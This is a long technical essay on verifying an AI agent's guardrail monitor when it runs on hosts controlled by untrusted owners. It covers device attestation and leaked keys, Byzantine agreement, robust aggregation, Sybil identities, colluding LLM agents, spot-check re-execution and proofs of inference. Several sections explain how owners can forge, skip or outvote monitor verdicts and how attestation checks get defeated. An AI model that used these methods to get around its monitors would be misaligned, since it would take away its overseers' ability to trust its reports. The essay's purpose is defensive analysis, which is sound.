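A server that the phone's owner doesn't control has to verify the result. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* warns developers against validating certificates on the phone, since a compromised system could falsify the result. *SafetyNOT* (Ibrahim, Imran and Bianchi, 2021) examined 163,773 leading apps and found 62 that tried to use SafetyNet, Play Integrity's predecessor. None used it entirely correctly, and more than half made the mistake of checking the result on the phone. The researchers defeated the check in 16 of the 21 apps that changed their behaviour when they detected tampering. They didn't need to break SafetyNet, because they could exploit the way the apps used it.

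Even when a server checks everything it receives, the checks reveal little about an agent's conduct. *Aegon* (2026) proposes that AI agents on Android phones sign receipts for the web content they use, with keys held in StrongBox, but the signature doesn't show that the receipt is true. *I-HITL* (2026), which proposes that a person approve an agent's actions by phone, has a similar weakness. The secure hardware can confirm that the fingerprint or face matched, but it has no record of what was on the screen, so the service has to rely on the app to have shown the person the real request.

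### Leaked keys and the repair

A permanent attestation key unique to each phone would let any app track the phone's owner. Android Open Source Project's *9.11. Keys and Credentials*, part of the rules for Android 9, therefore required manufacturers to share each key among many phones and suggested batches of 100,000. Google supplied the secret keys, and the manufacturers loaded them onto the phones in the factory.

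Some manufacturers failed to protect their phones' attestation keys. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes*, a guide for companies that rely on attestation, explains that manufacturers often stored the keys in files that only the intended phone could decrypt, but development software also accepted unencrypted keys for testing. Google forbids unencrypted keys on phones for sale but can't fully automate the check, and some keys leaked. Anyone with a leaked key can make a modified device pass as genuine without touching the phones the key was made for.

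Google revokes leaked keys. It finds them by analysing attestation data, watching social media and taking reports from researchers, then adds them to a public list that servers should consult. Google says it usually revokes a key within several days of discovery, but can take longer if many phones would lose their attestation. A-SIT Plus cites community reports that traded keys often last from a few days to a couple of weeks, though neither this figure nor Google's covers leaked keys that nobody noticed.

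Revocation also punishes honest owners, because when Google revokes a key shared by a batch of devices, every device in the batch fails the check.

To avoid this, Google changed how phones get their keys. Bires (2022), in *Upgrading Android Attestation*, describes the new method, remote key provisioning:

1. The phone generates a permanent key pair inside its secure hardware, and the manufacturer sends Google only the public half.
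2. Once online, the phone generates attestation keys and signs a request for Google to certify them.
3. Google checks the request against the public key it has on file and returns short-lived certificates.
4. The phone uses a different attestation key for each app, so that apps can't compare keys to track the owner.

Bires expected certificates to last up to two months, but by August 2026 phones were replacing their keys every 14 days. Factories no longer handle the secret keys, and Google can refuse new certificates to a single compromised phone.

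Google says that key leaks affect only the older method. That is a fair description of factory leaks, but under the newer method, an owner who extracted a key from the secure hardware, as researchers have done with server processors, could still forge reports until Google noticed. Google could then cut off that one phone instead of 100,000.

The change has also been slow. In 2022, Google planned to require remote provisioning from Android 13, but only devices launched with Android 16 depend on it entirely. Older phones with factory keys can't switch, so a service that requires the stronger guarantee today has to turn their owners away.

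### When cheating pays

Neither revocation nor short-lived keys make forgery impossible. They make it less profitable, which a simple sum can show. If it costs C to extract a key, the key serves N devices before revocation, and each device gains g by cheating, then cheating pays when

N × g > C

In an invented example, extracting a key costs $20,000, each device that uses it earns the cheats $5, and 500 more devices start using it every day. The cheats break even on the eighth day, at 4,000 devices.

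| What the defender does | Devices served (N) | Total gain | Result after the $20,000 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revokes the key after 14 days | 7,000 | $35,000 | $15,000 profit |
| Revokes the key after 3 days | 1,500 | $7,500 | $12,500 loss |
| Issues per-device keys and stops each at 10 devices | 10 | $50 | $19,950 loss |

Faster detection turns the cheats' profit into a loss without making the key harder to extract. But when a batch of phones shares a key, the service has a reason to delay revoking it, because revocation locks out honest owners too. If the batch contains 100,000 phones and each honest owner locked out costs the service $1 in complaints and lost business, revocation costs $100,000. The cheats take $2,500 more each day, so their gains would take 40 days to match that cost. With a separate key for each phone, revocation costs $1 and the service has no reason to wait.

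The third row depends on someone noticing that one phone is passing checks for ten devices. Apple and Google both provide a count for this purpose. Apple's *Assessing fraud risk* describes a count of the keys a device has had attested in the past 30 days, which should be low. Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* describes a count for the past hour, meant to catch abusers who commonly use real phones to produce valid verdicts and pass them to bots elsewhere. This is called a relay attack, and it doesn't require a stolen key. In the Apple forum thread *How can a compromised device pass attestations*, a developer asked about it after hearing that a compromised device can still pass App Attest. An Apple engineer replied that the warning refers to a device that someone sets up solely for this kind of use.

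The calculation also changes if extraction gets cheaper with practice. Suppose the $20,000 went on research and each further key costs only $30. A key that serves ten devices then earns a $20 profit, and the cheat recovers the research cost after 1,000 keys. If the limit were five devices, each key would bring in $25 and lose $5, so the cheat would never recover it. Low limits therefore matter most once someone has published a method. They also work only if the cheat can't cheaply use fake identities to pass off one phone as many.

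The shop's owner, by contrast, needs only one device, and the price list might be worth $3,000 in bargaining. At $20,000 a key, cheating would lose money. It would pay if someone else had already extracted the key and sold copies cheaply, and a single use is unlikely to attract Google's attention. A-SIT Plus takes a similar view, that leaked keys suit people who control the device and reuse the key carefully, but are a poor fit for mass fraud, where phishing is cheaper. The seller would do better to require a remotely provisioned key than to rely on revocation.

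### Did the defenders need certainty?

Apple and Google don't promise that their device checks will always hold up. Google tells developers not to make Play Integrity their only defence against abuse, and recommends a range of responses, such as setting limits or asking for more proof of identity. Apple advises developers to assess the risk before blocking anyone. A bank can follow this advice because it also has passwords, spending limits and its own record of each transfer, which remain in place if an attestation is false.

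Most developers have not used attestation. *AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026) found no trace of Play Integrity or SafetyNet in roughly 90% of the 125,421 Android apps it searched. The figure for banking apps was 89.7%. Of the banking apps that contained either, about three quarters had only SafetyNet, which Google shut down completely in January 2025. Direct use of key attestation is rarer still. *KeyDroid* (2025) found that apps requested an attestation certificate for only 0.98% of the keys they generated.

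These numbers don't measure how well attestation works. Some developers may have decided that their other defences are enough, while others have probably neglected attestation. Popular apps, which have more to lose, had moved to Play Integrity at a much higher rate. MacDonald and Herwig also report Google's suggestion that apps using Play Integrity features see 80% less unauthorized use. If that is right, the checks are worth having despite the leaks. But Google runs the service, and developers who adopt it may also be more likely to take other precautions.

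Video and games show that how well a check holds up depends heavily on what the cheat gains. A streaming service encrypts a film and gives the key only to approved players. Once one person has made an unprotected copy, everyone else can watch it without breaking any protection, so N is the whole audience for pirated films. After programmers broke the protection on DVDs in 1999, the industry designed Blu-ray so that it could revoke a compromised player's keys, but revocation protects only discs made afterwards and can't recall existing copies. Studios can at most hope to delay copying and make it inconvenient.

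A cheater in an online game has to keep cheating in every match, so even if anti-cheat software finds altered programs on the player's machine a week late, a ban still stops any further gain. The game's server also receives every move, which gives it evidence that doesn't come from the player's device. This may partly explain why 95% of the 20,000 Android games in *AttestLens* contained neither Google service, though many of them probably have no online opponents to protect. Putting less trusted devices together on the same multiplayer server, as Google suggests developers could do, would mean that cheaters mostly spoil the game for one another.

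The paper seller has both kinds of problem. A false report about the monthly budget is like cheating in a game, since the seller can stop supplying the shop when it finds out. The price list is more like a film, because catching the owner doesn't recover a copy that a rival already has.

### Owners who change their own phones

Device attestation penalizes some people who aren't cheating. Someone may replace the manufacturer's software to gain privacy, remove unwanted apps or keep an old phone secure after the manufacturer has stopped updating it. Google's middle grade requires a certified manufacturer's system, so such a phone fails however well the owner maintains it. Critics object that people who bought a device should decide what runs on it, and that a company shouldn't be able to make banking or travel depend on keeping its software. *Play Integrity API*, a copy of a Wikipedia article,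 records activists' concern that the service may violate competition laws such as the European Union's Digital Markets Act.

Google replies that Play Integrity blocks nobody, since it provides information and developers decide what to do with it, and that a phone whose owner has taken full control can still earn the basic grade. This is true but doesn't help much if an app that people need accepts only the higher grades. Some people who never modified their phones also get lower grades. When Google added the requirement for a recent security update in May 2025, it estimated that the number of top-grade verdicts would fall by about 14.5%.

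Attestation doesn't have to favour the manufacturer's software. The hardware can report which operating system started, and whoever relies on that report can choose to accept an alternative. The Auditor app from GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, already does something like this using the phone's standard hardware attestation, according to a project member in the forum thread *Attestation key provisioning server choice precisions for the noob that i am*. A bank could accept GrapheneOS in the same way if it were willing to keep its own list of approved systems.

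That would help owners who install a different system, but not those who want the power to change any program while it runs. A relying party can't give them the same trust, because they could use this power to alter the check. The owner's interest conflicts with the relying party's, and which should give way depends on how easily the owner can go elsewhere. A paper seller that insists on an unmodified phone may lose a customer to a rival, but citizens have no alternative provider when a government makes the same demand for an identity document.

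The German interior ministry's *Mobile Device Vulnerability Management Concept*, which covers the country's planned digital identity wallet, describes Google's Play Integrity service as useful against tampering. It also says that it is unclear how Google's servers reach their verdicts, and that people often target the service with leaked attestation keys. The project's checklist still asks for Play Integrity's top grade on phones with Android 13 or later. However, the ministry adds that key attestation can prove the same thing about how a phone started, and could let the wallet support versions of Android without Google's services.

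## Can many untrusted hosts check one another?

The methods so far cover what one owner can prove about a single host. A paper seller with many customers can also compare their reports. Suppose ten print shops run the same purchasing agent and monitor, and each sends the seller a monthly count of rule violations. Some owners may be Byzantine, meaning their hosts may send any false report and collude with others. If enough shops are honest, the seller might learn something reliable from the group without trusting any one member.

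### Agreeing on what a shop reported

The oldest results concern hosts that keep a shared record with nobody in charge. Suppose the shops hold copies of one another's verdicts, so that the seller can ask any of them. A dishonest shop could tell one neighbour that its check passed and another that it failed. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this as a problem for generals who surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. In a solution, all honest hosts must record the same value, and if the sender is honest, that value must be the one it sent.

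Three hosts can't meet these requirements if one of them lies. Say shop A tells shop B "passed", and shop C tells B that A said "refused". Either C is lying about A's message, or A sent the two shops different messages, and B can't tell which. B must record "passed" if A is honest, and since B can't rule that out, it always has to record whatever A told it. The same reasoning applies to C. So if A is the liar and sends them different messages, the two honest shops end up with different records.

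Four hosts can agree on a verdict even if one of them sends false messages, in the sense that the other hosts all record the same result. A sends its verdict to B, C and D, each of them forwards it to the other two, and each records the majority of the three values it holds. If D forwards a false value, B and C each still hold two copies of the verdict A sent. If A is the faulty host, B, C and D forward accurately what they received, so they hold the same three values and record the same result.

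In general, reaching agreement when m hosts lie takes at least 3m + 1 hosts in total. Lamport and colleagues prove this from the fact that three hosts can't cope with one liar. If 3m hosts could cope with m liars, three hosts could cope with one by each simulating m hosts. Approximate agreement requires just as many hosts.

Ten hosts can therefore tolerate three liars, but this method requires them to exchange 3,609 messages to settle one host's verdict. Four hosts exchange nine messages under the same method.

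Digital signatures remove the lower limit on the number of hosts. If A signs its verdicts, B and C can show each other the contradictory messages it sent them, and both know that only A could have signed them. The honest hosts can then agree no matter how many of the others lie, as long as messages between honest hosts arrive.

A seller that collects a signed report directly from each shop keeps the record itself, so it needs almost none of this. But it still has to decide what to conclude from ten reports when some may be false.

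### Averages that survive some liars

Suppose the seller wants to know how often the agent breaks the rules before deciding whether to keep taking its orders. Seven honest shops report 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 violations per thousand actions, an average of 3. The other three owners lie. If they all report 0, the average of the ten reports falls to 2.1 and the agent looks safer than it is. If they all report 1,000 to discredit the agent, the average rises to 302.1. Even one liar could move an ordinary average by any amount.

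Robust aggregation combines the reports so that a limited number of false ones can shift the result only slightly. Three rules are common, where n is the number of reports and f is the number of liars the seller wants to withstand:

- The median is the middle report, or the average of the middle two.
- The trimmed mean drops the f lowest and f highest reports and averages the rest.
- Krum adds up the squared distances from each report to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and selects the report with the smallest total.

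| What the three liars report | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 302.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3 |

Krum gives exactly the right answer against the crude lies. But when the liars report 2, their reports are close to those of the two lowest honest shops, and Krum's answer drops to 2. The ordinary mean does better against that lie than any of the robust rules. The robust rules are still worth using because they limit the damage from the worst lie.

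Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, provide a common measure of how good such rules are. They work on the training of a model across many machines, where each report is a long list of numbers, but their definition also covers single numbers. An aggregation rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any reports x₁, …, xₙ and every group S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) · Σ_{i∈S} ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²

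Here x̄_S is the average of the reports in S. If S is the honest group, the left side is the squared error of the rule's answer, and the right side is κ times the variance of the honest reports (their average squared distance from their mean). The inequality has to hold for every group of that size because the seller doesn't know which shops are honest. A smaller κ gives a stronger guarantee.

In the example, the variance of the honest reports is 4/7, or about 0.57. The median misses the honest average by 0.5, so its squared error is 0.25, about 0.44 times the variance. Other sets of reports would give a worse ratio. Allouah and colleagues prove that no rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 0.75 for three liars among ten. Even a rule that reached this limit would guarantee only an answer within about 0.65 of the honest average of 3.

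The rules differ most when liars are rare. With one liar among 100 hosts, the limit on κ is about 0.01. Up to constant factors, the trimmed mean comes close to that limit, while κ stays near 1 for the median and Krum, partly because the middle report can differ from the average even when every host is honest.

Allouah and colleagues improve the weaker rules by first replacing each report with the average of the n − f reports closest to it, including itself. If the three liars report 1,000, the seven reports closest to any honest shop's report are the seven honest ones. Every honest report is then replaced by their average, which is exactly 3, and the median is also 3.

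They tested this extra step on 17 machines that together trained a model to recognise handwritten digits. Four machines were attackers, and the honest ones had very different data from one another. Under the worst of five attacks, the step raised the model's best accuracy from 19% to 75% with the median and from 10% to 70% with Krum. Without attackers, the model reached 98%.

### How many liars are too many?

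No rule works once half the hosts lie. If five shops report 3 and five report 0, the seller can't tell from the numbers which group to believe. The guarantee also weakens before that point, since f/(n − 2f) rises from 0.75 with three liars among ten to 2 with four.

Hosts that train a model together face a lower limit if their data differ. At each step of training, a host computes a gradient, which describes how to change the model so that it fits that host's own data better. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, describe the honest hosts' differences with two numbers, G and B. The variance of the honest gradients must be at most G² + B²‖g‖², where g is their average. G allows for a fixed amount of disagreement, and B for disagreement that grows with the size of the average gradient. They prove that no method can guarantee a useful result unless

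f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

This limit is called the breakdown point. It is one half if B is 0, one third if B is 1, and one quarter if B² is 2. Below it, some error is still unavoidable, in proportion to

f · G² / (n − (2 + B²)f)

With three liars among ten, this comes to 0.75 G² if B is 0 and 3 G² if B is 1, so the same liars can do four times as much damage in the second case. The proof uses the same idea as the three-host argument. The server receives one set of reports that fits two different guesses about who is honest, and no single model is good under both.

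An experiment with the digit images supports the lower limit. Each of ten honest machines held images of only one digit, and between one and nine dishonest machines sent reversed gradients. Allouah and colleagues tried four robust rules, each with the averaging step, and all four failed once more than a quarter of the machines were dishonest, which the older limit of one half cannot explain.

More computing can't remove the error that liars cause when the honest hosts' data differ. In *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) separate this error from the part that shrinks as the hosts do more work. They prove that, for a rule of given quality, the minimum for this error grows in proportion to the differences in the data and to the square root of the fraction of liars. They also design training methods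 that essentially reach this minimum, so a cleverer method could do little better.

### One owner with many names

All these limits depend on the number of liars, so the seller can't rely on them if one liar can pose as several customers. Suppose the dishonest owner of one print shop opens eight customer accounts and reports 0 violations from each. With the seven honest shops, the seller has 15 reports, and the median is 0.

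Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), gave this trick its name and asked whether a network could prevent it without a central authority. One idea is to make each newcomer use up some resource, for example by solving a puzzle that takes a lot of computing or by storing a large block of data that can't be compressed. Douceur proves four limits on such tests:

1. A cheat with ten times the resources of the weakest acceptable host can pass as ten hosts.
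2. Unless the tester tests everyone at the same time, a cheat can pass as any number of hosts by using one computer for each test in turn.
3. If the tester accepts newcomers that a certain number of existing members vouch for, that number of colluding members can introduce as many fakes as they like.
4. Unless all the honest members run their tests at the same time, even a cheat with very little computing power can pass as several hosts.

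The first limit alone would defeat the paper seller, because a puzzle that an old office computer can solve in reasonable time is trivial for someone who rents a few servers for an hour.

Douceur concludes that a large network needs an authority to certify identities, although the authority may be implicit. Systems that identify hosts by their internet addresses rely on the body that allocates the addresses. Systems that use keys built into hardware, as attestation does, rely on whoever vouches for the keys, and an owner can still get several identities by buying several machines. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* agrees that only certification could eliminate the problem, but adds that the authority must give each participant exactly one identity and that Douceur doesn't explain how.

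The paper seller is in a better position than an open network, because it delivers to real addresses and can look up who owns each business. Those checks would expose eight accounts at one address, but they might miss someone who owns four shops through four companies, and those shops would share an interest in lying.

### What the other shops can't see

Robust aggregation protects a statistic about the whole group. The seller also wants to know whether one particular agent stayed within its budget and kept the price list private, and the other nine shops have no information about that.

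Suppose the owner sends the price list to a rival and then reports three violations per thousand actions, the same as a typical honest shop. The median is still accurate, and the false report looks the least suspicious of the ten, while a careful shop that had no violations looks dishonest. Allouah and colleagues describe the same difficulty in training, where it is hard to tell a Byzantine machine from an honest one with unusual data. If the seller punished every unusual report, it would punish the careful shop and encourage the others to report three.

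Agreement doesn't help with this either. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their method can then guarantee only that every processor uses the same meaningless value. For important inputs they recommend several separate devices, such as extra radars in a missile defence system, which help because they all cover the same sky. The shop's agent has few other witnesses, and if it sent a message to a rival, only the rival among them would know.

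The group's figures are still useful for decisions about the group. If the robust average is far too high, the seller can stop accepting orders from that agent, whichever shop runs it. An unusually good report might also be a reason to look more closely at the shop that sent it, but it isn't evidence that the owner lied.

### Running the same check on several hosts

Hosts can check one another much more directly if they all do the same work, which is called replicated execution. Several processors run the same computation, and a majority vote decides the result. Lamport and colleagues knew of no other way to make a computer system reliable, apart from building it with reliable parts.

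The seller could send the same records to monitors on three hosts with different owners and accept a verdict that at least two of them return. A single dishonest host could not change the result. To outvote m dishonest hosts, the seller needs 2m + 1 hosts in total. This is fewer than the 3m + 1 needed for hosts to reach agreement among themselves, because the seller hands out the input and counts the votes. Only the monitor should run on several hosts, since three copies of the agent would order the paper three times.

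This method can replace a TEE for a verdict on fixed records. The seller doesn't need to know which program any one host loaded or whether the host's owner altered it, as long as most of the hosts are honest and independent. The method fails if the three owners are secretly the same person, which is why Douceur's result matters here too.

A majority vote works only if the honest hosts all use the same input and produce the same output from it. The input still comes from the shop, so replication gives the seller no more source integrity than an enclave did.

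Honest hosts can also receive different inputs by accident. Lamport and colleagues describe two processors that read a clock just as it advances, so that one gets the old time and the other the new. Monitors that each look up a supplier's current price could disagree in the same way. The seller can avoid this by having one party record the price and send it to all the monitors, but then every verdict depends on that party.

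The requirement for identical outputs is easy to meet for the budget rule, because every honest host that adds up the same orders gets the same total. It is much harder to meet for a guardrail that uses a language model, since these models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose an honest copy of the guardrail flags a certain message in 80% of runs. Three honest copies will then all agree only 52% of the time, so a host that disagrees with the others isn't necessarily lying.

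This disagreement can make a dishonest copy hard to detect. With three honest copies, the majority flags the message about 90% of the time. If one of the three always returns "passed", both honest copies must flag the message to form a majority, which happens 64% of the time. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) calls consistent output from such models a key challenge for using their answers in automatic contracts on a blockchain.

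### Language-model agents with faulty peers

Some researchers have therefore stopped requiring identical outputs and let the agents judge one another's answers. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) connected seven agents, six of them faulty, and gave more weight to answers that an agent was more confident in. In the version that worked best, a small program estimated this confidence from the model's internal activity. When all the agents could communicate with one another, one of the seven had the right answer at the start and all seven had it at the end, both on school mathematics and on a test of safe behaviour.

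Lamport and colleagues showed that, without signatures, hosts can reliably agree only if fewer than a third of them lie. Six liars among seven would also win any simple majority vote. But those limits apply to liars who act in the most damaging way, while Zheng and colleagues built their networks from stronger and weaker models. They also used only ten questions per task, chosen so that strong models usually succeeded and weak ones usually failed. A weak model may well show low confidence when it makes a mistake, but an operator who wants to cheat can claim high confidence.

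In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) put four honest agents that used GPT-5.6-sol together with three liars that gave a weaker model's answers and claimed to be completely certain. On their own, the honest agents solved every problem in a set from a mathematics competition. After all seven exchanged answers under Zheng and colleagues' rule, the majority of the honest agents was right on only 10% of the problems. In another test, with smaller models, a single liar among seven agents reduced this figure to zero.

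Lee and colleagues propose that each agent ignore what the others claim about themselves and score their answers itself. It then discards up to three of the lowest-scoring answers, if they score below its own, and reconsiders its answer. The honest majority was right on 93.3% of the competition problems this way, despite the three liars. However, seven agents that go through six rounds make 91 calls to a model instead of seven. The tests covered only networks of seven or nine agents and one kind of lie. The method also depends on agents that can recognise a good answer, and an overconfident agent may discard the correct one.

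Jo uses one group of agents to write answers and another to score them on five criteria. The system combines the scores with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores. In a test on one question, eight honest evaluators still selected a correct answer when six colluding evaluators gave full marks to a bad one. With seven colluders, the bad answer won, even though the honest evaluators were in the majority.

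The honest evaluators often disagreed. Their scores for one correct answer ranged from 19 to 100 out of 100, and a wrong answer ranked fourth out of ten. Jo warns that such variation gives liars room to influence the result, and Allouah and colleagues found the same effect in training. The bad answers in this test contained inserted advertisements, which honest evaluators could easily spot, so fewer colluders might have been enough to promote a subtler false answer.

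All three projects gave every agent the full question. An agent that doubts another's solution to a mathematics problem can work through the problem itself, but it can't determine from a shop's report whether the owner phoned a rival, however well it reasons.

### More copies, more places to leak

Replication also makes it harder to keep data secret. Douceur notes that networks copy a task to several hosts to protect its integrity, but split a task into pieces to protect privacy, so that no host sees all of it. A monitor that looks for the price list in outgoing messages needs both the list and the messages, so every host that runs a copy gets both.

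Suppose each host has a 5% chance of being dishonest, independently of the others. A dishonest host lies about the verdict and leaks whatever it receives.

| Hosts that run the monitor | Chance that most of them lie | Chance that at least one leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 30% |

Seven hosts make a false verdict very unlikely, but there is almost a one in three chance that someone leaks the price list. The seller may accept that risk for the budget rule, since the records contain only the shop's purchases. The shop's owner might object to showing them to six other businesses, especially if some are also print shops. The seller could instead rerun a sample of the checks on its own computer. This would keep the price list away from other hosts, but the owner would still have to hand over the shop's records.

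## Can proofs or re-execution replace trust in the host?

The paper seller doesn't have to trust the shop's computer if it can rerun the monitor's checks, which requires the monitor's code, the input to each check and the verdict the shop reported. If the rerun gives a different verdict, the shop's report was wrong, no matter which processor produced it or who had access to the computer's case. If the seller can't rerun the checks, the shop may be able to attach a cryptographic proof that it computed the verdict correctly.

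### Rerunning a random sample

Suppose the shop's agent takes 1,000 actions in a month. The seller can rerun the whole budget check, since adding up a few orders costs almost nothing. Looking for hints of the price list in every outgoing message takes a language model, so the seller might rerun only some of those checks. If the owner skipped the check on a share σ of the actions, and the seller reruns k actions chosen at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one skipped check is

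1 − (1 − σ)^k

Each choice misses the skipped checks with probability 1 − σ, and the owner escapes detection only if all k choices miss. If σ is 5% and k is 60, the probability of this is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so the seller catches the owner about 95% of the time.

The owner has to commit to the complete log before the seller draws the sample. Otherwise, an owner who knew which 60 actions would be sampled could run the check on those and skip it on others. A Merkle tree is a convenient way to commit. The owner hashes every log entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the top hash, is left, and sends it to the seller. The owner can later reveal any single entry along with the ten or so hashes that connect it to the top hash, but can't alter an entry without changing the top hash. The seller sees only the 60 sampled entries, and the other 940 stay private.

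Re-execution gives the seller no more source integrity than an enclave does, because the sample can't include an action that the owner left out of the log.

Re-execution can also miss a skipped check. If the owner wrote "passed" without running the monitor, and the monitor would have passed the message, the rerun will match the log. To detect this, the seller could require each log entry to include something that is hard to guess without running the check, such as the guardrail's exact numerical score.

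Spot checks work well against an owner who routinely skips checks, perhaps to save money, but poorly against a single lie. Suppose the owner ran the monitor faithfully 999 times and falsified only the verdict on the message that gave away the price list. The chance that 60 reruns include that message is 6%. If the lie is worth $3,000 in bargaining, it is unprofitable only if getting caught costs the owner more than $50,000, which is over four years' worth of paper at $1,000 a month.

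### When the check is a language model

A language model may answer the same question differently when it is rerun, even if nobody has changed anything. Computers round after each step of arithmetic, so the order of the steps can affect the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. On a GPU, the order depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the GPU is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model, with random choice switched off, produced 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs on the same input.

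Token-DiFR, the paper's main method, tolerates this noise. A model generates text one token at a time. At each step, it gives every possible token a score, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so a verifier with the same seed gets the same numbers.

Suppose the guardrail scores "refused" at 3.1 and "passed" at 2.6. Adding the random numbers 0.4 and 0.7 gives totals of 3.5 and 3.3, so the guardrail answers "refused". Rounding on the seller's machine might turn 3.5 into 3.49, which wouldn't change the answer. If the shop reports "passed", the seller records a gap of about 0.2 between the expected and reported answers. Honest hosts also produce gaps occasionally, when two totals are almost equal. A host that runs a different model produces more and larger gaps, so the verifier averages them over many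 tokens.

In tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly between an honest host and the verifier. About 300 tokens were enough to detect a host that had compressed the model's weights to four bits each, a common way to save money. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, because a slightly altered model still writes the same token more than 95% of the time. The verifier does less work than the host, since it can process a finished text in one pass instead of writing it token by token.

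These figures measure how well the method detects a host that always runs the wrong model. A guardrail that answers in one word would need 300 checks to produce 300 tokens. A single forged verdict would be detectable only if the genuine guardrail had a high probability of giving the other answer.

To rerun a check, the seller needs the model's weights, the full input, the random seed and the host's exact method of choosing tokens. The seed is unnecessary if the guardrail always picks the highest-scoring token. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a host could run the right model only at that setting and a cheaper one at other settings, but this doesn't matter for a guardrail that always picks the highest-scoring token.

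They also tested compressed fingerprints of the model's internal values, which can reveal four-bit compression from two tokens. But a fingerprint shows only that the model could have processed the text, not that the model wrote it, so a host could write "passed" itself and still supply a perfect fingerprint.

Access to the weights is the main obstacle. Anyone can download Llama Guard 3, but companies such as OpenAI keep the weights of their best models secret, so outsiders can test only how those models behave. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for one-word answers to requests such as naming a random number between 1 and 100. Models favour different answers, so the pattern of answers helps identify them. With the full set of questions, the test could be set to reject 7.3% of genuine models and accept 7.3% of impostors. With about 120 questions, both rates were 10.6%.

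Such a test can pick out suspicious services for a closer look. There may be many, since an audit Bruckner cites found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the published weights. But the test can't show which model judged a particular message.

The host can also commit to all of the model's internal values and then reveal a few that the verifier picks. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), committing took 5.8 milliseconds for a model with seven billion parameters, while zkLLM, an earlier system that proves the whole computation, took 388 seconds. The faster method relies on "separability", roughly the assumption that a substitute model would produce noticeably different internal values. The host must also disclose the weights used to compute the values it reveals.

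### How a proof can be cheaper to check than to make

A zero-knowledge proof of inference removes the need to reveal weights. It shows that a model with certain secret weights turned a given input into a given output. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, describes a typical procedure:

1. The host publishes a commitment to the model's weights, in this case the top hash of a Merkle tree.
2. The host runs the model and computes a proof that the committed weights produce this output from this input.
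3. The verifier checks the proof against the commitment, the input and the output.

Wang's system makes a separate proof for each layer of the model. The verifier also checks that each layer's output matches the next layer's input, by comparing commitments to them.

The verifier can do far less work than the host because random tests can check a calculation without repeating it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), matrix B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the host claims that their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks two random numbers, 3 and 5. Multiplying B by them gives 45 and 61, and multiplying A by those results gives 167 and 379. Multiplying C by 3 and 5 also gives 167 and 379, as it should if C is correct. If the host had written 51 instead of 50, the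 second number would be 384, which doesn't match 379.

For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes about 69 billion multiplications, and this test takes about 50 million. The host must fix C before it learns the random numbers, or it could choose an error that the test would miss. For the same reason, the shop's owner has to commit to the log before the seller draws a sample.

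Real proof systems apply related tests to values that stay hidden. They usually get the random numbers by hashing the host's commitments, a technique called the Fiat–Shamir transform. The host can then make the proof alone, and anyone can check it later.

### What FlashProve and Sable cost

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users currently can't tell whether an answer came from the advertised model or from a cheaper one that a routing service substituted. Anthropic also hopes proofs of inference could help verify that AI companies comply with requirements on the pace of development.

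FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, about 16 billion of which are used for each token. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that FlashProve processes about 111 tokens a second on one H100 GPU and hides the weights, and that its proofs are about 18.8 MB each. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that proving takes about 71 to 93 times as much time per GPU as prefill, the stage in which a model reads its input, on an ordinary server with eight H100s. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a similar range of 70 to 95 times.

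By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the model's top choice after a passage of 1,024 tokens. It doesn't cover random sampling, and if the host cuts a reply short, the proof still passes for the shorter reply. These limits are serious for a chatbot, but the proof still suits a guardrail that reads a short message and answers with one word.

Solberg's own system, Sable, covers every token of a reply, including random choices and the decision to stop, for texts of up to 16,384 tokens. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. For a model with 32 billion parameters and a text of 4,096 tokens, proving takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU and costs 6.4 cents at public prices. If the shop needed 300 such checks a month, it would pay about $19, much less than the $138 for the enclave server in Jin and colleagues' experiments. However, each proof is 134.8 MiB, so the seller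 would receive over 40 gigabytes a month. Checking one proof takes 19 seconds on a single processor core.

Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg recommends it for models whose weights are public. A seller who has those weights and can read the input could also rerun the check, which would take about two seconds on the same GPU. Sable's proofs are therefore most useful when the person checking lacks a suitable GPU or when many people need to check the same answer. A host with secret weights needs something like FlashProve.

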